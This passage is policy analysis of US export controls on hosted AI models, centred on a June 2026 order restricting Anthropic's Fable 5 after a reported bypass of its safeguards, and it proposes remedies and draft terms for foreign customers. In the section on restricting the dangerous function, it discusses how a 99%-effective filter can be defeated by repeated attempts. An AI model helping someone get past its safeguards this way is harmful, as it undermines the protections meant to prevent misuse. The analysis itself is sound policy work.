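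A 0Y521 entry takes effect only when BIS publishes it, and the Defense and State departments must agree first. Exporters then need a licence for every country except Canada, and BIS decides applications case by case. The entry lapses after a year unless BIS renews it. BIS can normally renew it twice, provided the government has proposed the control to an international export-control group. BIS can renew it again only if the head of BIS finds that doing so serves national security or foreign policy. BIS must publish every renewal.

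BIS has already used the category for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered programs that train a neural network to find objects such as vehicles or houses in geospatial imagery. A program needed a licence only if it had all four features that BIS described. The control took effect on the day of publication, and the public then had two months to comment. BIS later extended it through 5 January 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Extended for Geospatial Imagery Software*. An unofficial June 2026 copy of the table, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, shows no later extension, so the control seems to have lapsed. During those three years, a foreign buyer could look up what BIS controlled and when the entry would expire.

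A public entry takes longer to issue than a letter. BIS published the geospatial rule 20 days after an official signed it on 17 December 2019, and the restriction on Fable 5 did not last that long. Officials could still act quickly by sending a letter that expires after 30 days unless they publish an entry to replace it. They would lose very little control, though they would have to persuade two other departments within a month.

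Companies also can't use BIS's ordinary appeals process against an entry in this category. They can ask BIS to amend the regulation, but in *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs*, Arent Fox wondered whether BIS had ever granted such a request. BIS may describe an item by model number, and if an entry named only Fable 5, customers wouldn't know how the next version would be treated. An entry also wouldn't settle whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

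### Approved customers in allied countries

With a licence exception for allied customers, a bank in Warsaw would know whether it qualified before it signed a contract. BIS already has a list of favoured countries for encryption exports, and the AI Diffusion Rule had one for model weights. Lutnick's June list showed that officials could sort users by employer within two weeks. But allies didn't get special treatment even after he lifted the controls. In July the administration was still keeping them from the most powerful models, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

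Approved customers might pass their access on to others. Officials had this worry about the South Korean telecommunications firm with access to Mythos. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* also mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though the report came from a single source and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter. Hosting the model partly addresses this risk, because the provider can watch for unusual use and close one account without affecting the others. Monitoring works better against a bank employee who shares a password than against an intelligence service that sends ordinary-looking questions through a real company.

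An exception also has to stay in force during an emergency. If officials can suspend it along with everything else, the bank gets a simpler application process but is no safer from a cutoff.

### Notice, deadlines and a way out

Existing customers could get time to move their work before an order takes effect. BIS gave Huawei's customers a temporary licence for this purpose, and data centres have 90 days under the November chip rule. But notice also gives an adversary time to act. For example, a Chinese laboratory that knew it would lose access to Fable 5 in two weeks could use that time to collect the model's answers and train its own model on them.

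Officials can limit that danger by allowing only existing customers to continue, at their usual volume and without the dangerous function. Even the June order did not end access immediately. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, but the programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that repeatedly sent Fable 5 a greeting, and the model was still replying at 9:57 pm Washington time, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. The script failed two minutes later. By then Anthropic's announcement had been public for at least 56 minutes, so anyone who wanted to misuse the model had some warning and faced no special limits.

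With a review deadline, customers would know how long a delay to plan for. De Mooy wants a maximum review period for new models, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. Similarly, under American encryption rules, a company can export many products 30 days after asking BIS to classify them, unless BIS objects or puts the request on hold.

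If models are released by default when the review period ends, a dangerous one could go on sale because officials ran out of time. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, includes a colleague's warning that some outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time developers gave them. The colleague wanted officials to use the full 30 days and saw advantages in longer periods. Allowing one extension with written reasons would help, but with a default of release, a slow review still puts the public at risk instead of delaying the customer.

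Stating what would end a restriction is much safer. BIS does this for its Unverified List, which names foreign companies it has been unable to check. A company can leave the list once BIS confirms that it is a legitimate business. In June Anthropic knew roughly what officials wanted, but its customers didn't. Officials could have announced that the order would end when CAISI, Commerce's AI testing centre, confirmed that a new filter blocked the reported bypass. They might fear being held to a condition that proves too weak, but they could revise it publicly. That would embarrass them without putting the model back online early.

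### Restrict the dangerous function

Most foreign customers don't need a model that finds flaws in software. If officials restricted only that function, the translation agency in Madrid could keep using the model. The provider wouldn't have to check anyone's nationality, because the block could apply to everyone.

The June dispute ended in roughly this way. Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

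Blocking 99% of attempts is less impressive against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had a separate 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

A provider can make its filter much harder to get past by closing an account after several blocked requests, and Anthropic says the few answers that do get through are too vague to help an attacker. Still, officials who fear a model's hidden abilities, rather than one known technique, may reasonably refuse to rely on a filter.

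### Let someone else check

BIS sent the June letter without interagency review, and several proposals would add a check from outside Commerce. De Mooy wants developers to receive written reasons and be able to appeal to another government authority. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule the decision. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a statutory agency to review AI security, with proportionate remedies.

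The courts currently offer limited protection. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the general law companies usually use to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger mostly has to argue that officials exceeded the Act or violated the Constitution. Showing that officials made an ordinary mistake about the evidence may not be enough.

Reviewers with security clearances could read the evidence without publishing it, and the order could stay in force during the review. This does little harm to security if they work quickly. It would help customers less than a published rule, because a bank would have to trust a decision whose reasons it couldn't read.

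Officials could tell customers how an order would end and still threaten developers with the loss of a product, which is what persuades developers to cooperate. Officials might object to all these remedies because they find uncertainty useful. Conner thinks the action against Anthropic influenced OpenAI when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6, and a developer that knew exactly how far it could go might cooperate less. But foreign banks can't make a developer cooperate, so keeping them uncertain adds little pressure.

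### Draft terms for a bank

The draft below combines several of these remedies for the bank in Warsaw, which uses an American hosted model to check loan files and write software. The time limits are examples.

1. The bank's staff and named contractors may use the model and its later versions without an individual licence. The bank keeps a record of who they are and may not resell access.
2. In an emergency, BIS may order the provider to block a dangerous function for all users at once. It may stop the whole model only if a named official finds in writing that a block would not be enough.
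3. If BIS stops the whole model, the bank may continue existing work for 14 days at its usual volume, with the dangerous function blocked. The official may shorten this period, even to nothing, by explaining in writing why it would be unsafe.
4. Within 24 hours, BIS publishes the kind of risk, the users affected, the condition for lifting the order and the date of the next decision.
5. Reviewers from outside Commerce examine the evidence within ten days. The order stays in force while they do so.
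6. The order ends after 30 days unless BIS has published an entry in the 0Y521 category to replace it.

The table shows how these terms would apply to the emergency of June 2026 if officials accepted a block at first. Warsaw is six hours ahead of Washington, so the letter would arrive there at 11:21 pm.

| Washington time | What happened in June | What would happen under the draft |
|---|---|---|
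| Friday 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the letter. Customers still have access and know nothing | BIS orders a block on hacking requests. The bank knows nothing |
| About 7 pm | Customers still have access | Anthropic sends all programming requests to an older model and tells users. The bank's programmers lose Fable 5, but its loan staff keep it |
| 9:59 pm | Willison's access fails. The error message recommends an older model, Opus 4.8 | Nothing more changes |
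| Saturday, 5:21 pm | Customers know that officials fear a bypass, but not what would end the order | The bank can read the condition and the date of the next decision |
| By 22 June | Customers are still waiting | Reviewers confirm, narrow or end the order |
| 26 June | Some American organisations regain Mythos 5. Fable 5 stays off | The loan staff still have Fable 5 |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls, and access returns the next day | The programmers get Fable 5 back if the new filter meets the condition |
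| 12 July | Access has been back for 11 days | The order ends if it is still in force and BIS has published no entry |

The first block has to be crude because Anthropic didn't have its more precise filter on the first evening. Sending all programming requests to an older model would annoy thousands of harmless users, but would disrupt far less than withdrawing Fable 5 from everyone.

Suppose officials decide on Friday evening that no block can be trusted and that even 14 days of limited use would be dangerous. The bank then loses all access that night, as it would have in June. Its only advantage over June is that it learns on Saturday what has to happen before the model returns. With a decision due in ten days, it might ask staff to check loan files by hand and put off signing with another provider.

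Officials could also make that finding every time, out of caution. The outside reviewers are meant to discourage this, but they would have little time to judge a technical emergency and would probably side with the government in most close cases.

### What providers can do themselves

Even under the current rules, providers can verify which organisation is behind each business account and ask those organisations to keep lists of users. If officials then restrict a group of customers, the provider has a better chance of cutting off only that group. But verification wouldn't help a foreign bank if the order covered every foreigner.

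Providers can also prepare a fallback. Willison's error message named an older model, but a program that wasn't written to switch would have stopped. A provider could offer automatic switching and let customers test their work on both models in advance. Some banks would prefer to switch by hand, since if a weaker model was switched in without notice to check loans, it could make mistakes that nobody noticed for days.

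HSF Kramer advises businesses to review their supplier contracts and contingency plans. A cutoff clause could require the provider to give refunds, help customers move their data, tell them about a cutoff order within an hour where the law allows it, and keep an older model available. The provider can't lawfully promise to keep serving a customer after officials forbid it.

Hosting a model abroad protects customers less than it seems to. To run Fable 5 in Frankfurt, Anthropic would have to export the model's weights, and it would still be subject to American orders. Foreign developers can make a stronger promise. According to Lawfare, the Japanese company Sakana has advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

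Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. It would score how much ability the bypass adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A shared scale could give officials a ready-made standard for when to act, though the companies can't require them to use it.

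Testing a model with governments before release doesn't guarantee anything either, since both Britain and the United States had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

None of these steps binds the government, because officials aren't party to a provider's contract and a private agreement is no defence to breaking export law. Anthropic's settlement was one-sided. The company offered the government computing power for research on top of its other promises, but Lutnick didn't promise to give notice of future orders or to limit them. Even a published regulation gives limited security, since BIS can amend it, often without asking for comments first. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that only legislation would bind the next administration as well as this one. Congress can repeal a law too, but customers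 would normally have warning.

### Which remedies give the best value?

The ranking below compares how much doubt each remedy removes for a foreign customer with how much control officials give up. It is a judgement, since nobody has measured either.

| Rank | Remedy | Doubt removed | Control given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stated condition for lifting an order | Much of the doubt about how it will end | Almost none |
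| 2 | A letter that expires unless BIS publishes an entry | Much of the doubt about what it covers and how long it lasts | Little |
| 3 | A block on the dangerous function | Most of it, for customers who don't need that function | Some, depending on the filter |
| 4 | A published threshold with secret tests | Some of the doubt about future models | Some |
| 5 | Quick outside review | Some, if customers trust the reviewers | Little |
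| 6 | Time for existing users to move | The fear of losing everything overnight | Some |
| 7 | Approved status for allied customers | A lot, but only for those who qualify | A fair amount |
| 8 | A deadline with release as the default | Most of the doubt about delay | The most |

The third and seventh rankings are the most debatable. If filters prove easy to bypass, blocking a function should rank near the bottom. Approved status could rank much higher for a bank that has few users and keeps good records, because officials would risk little by letting it continue.
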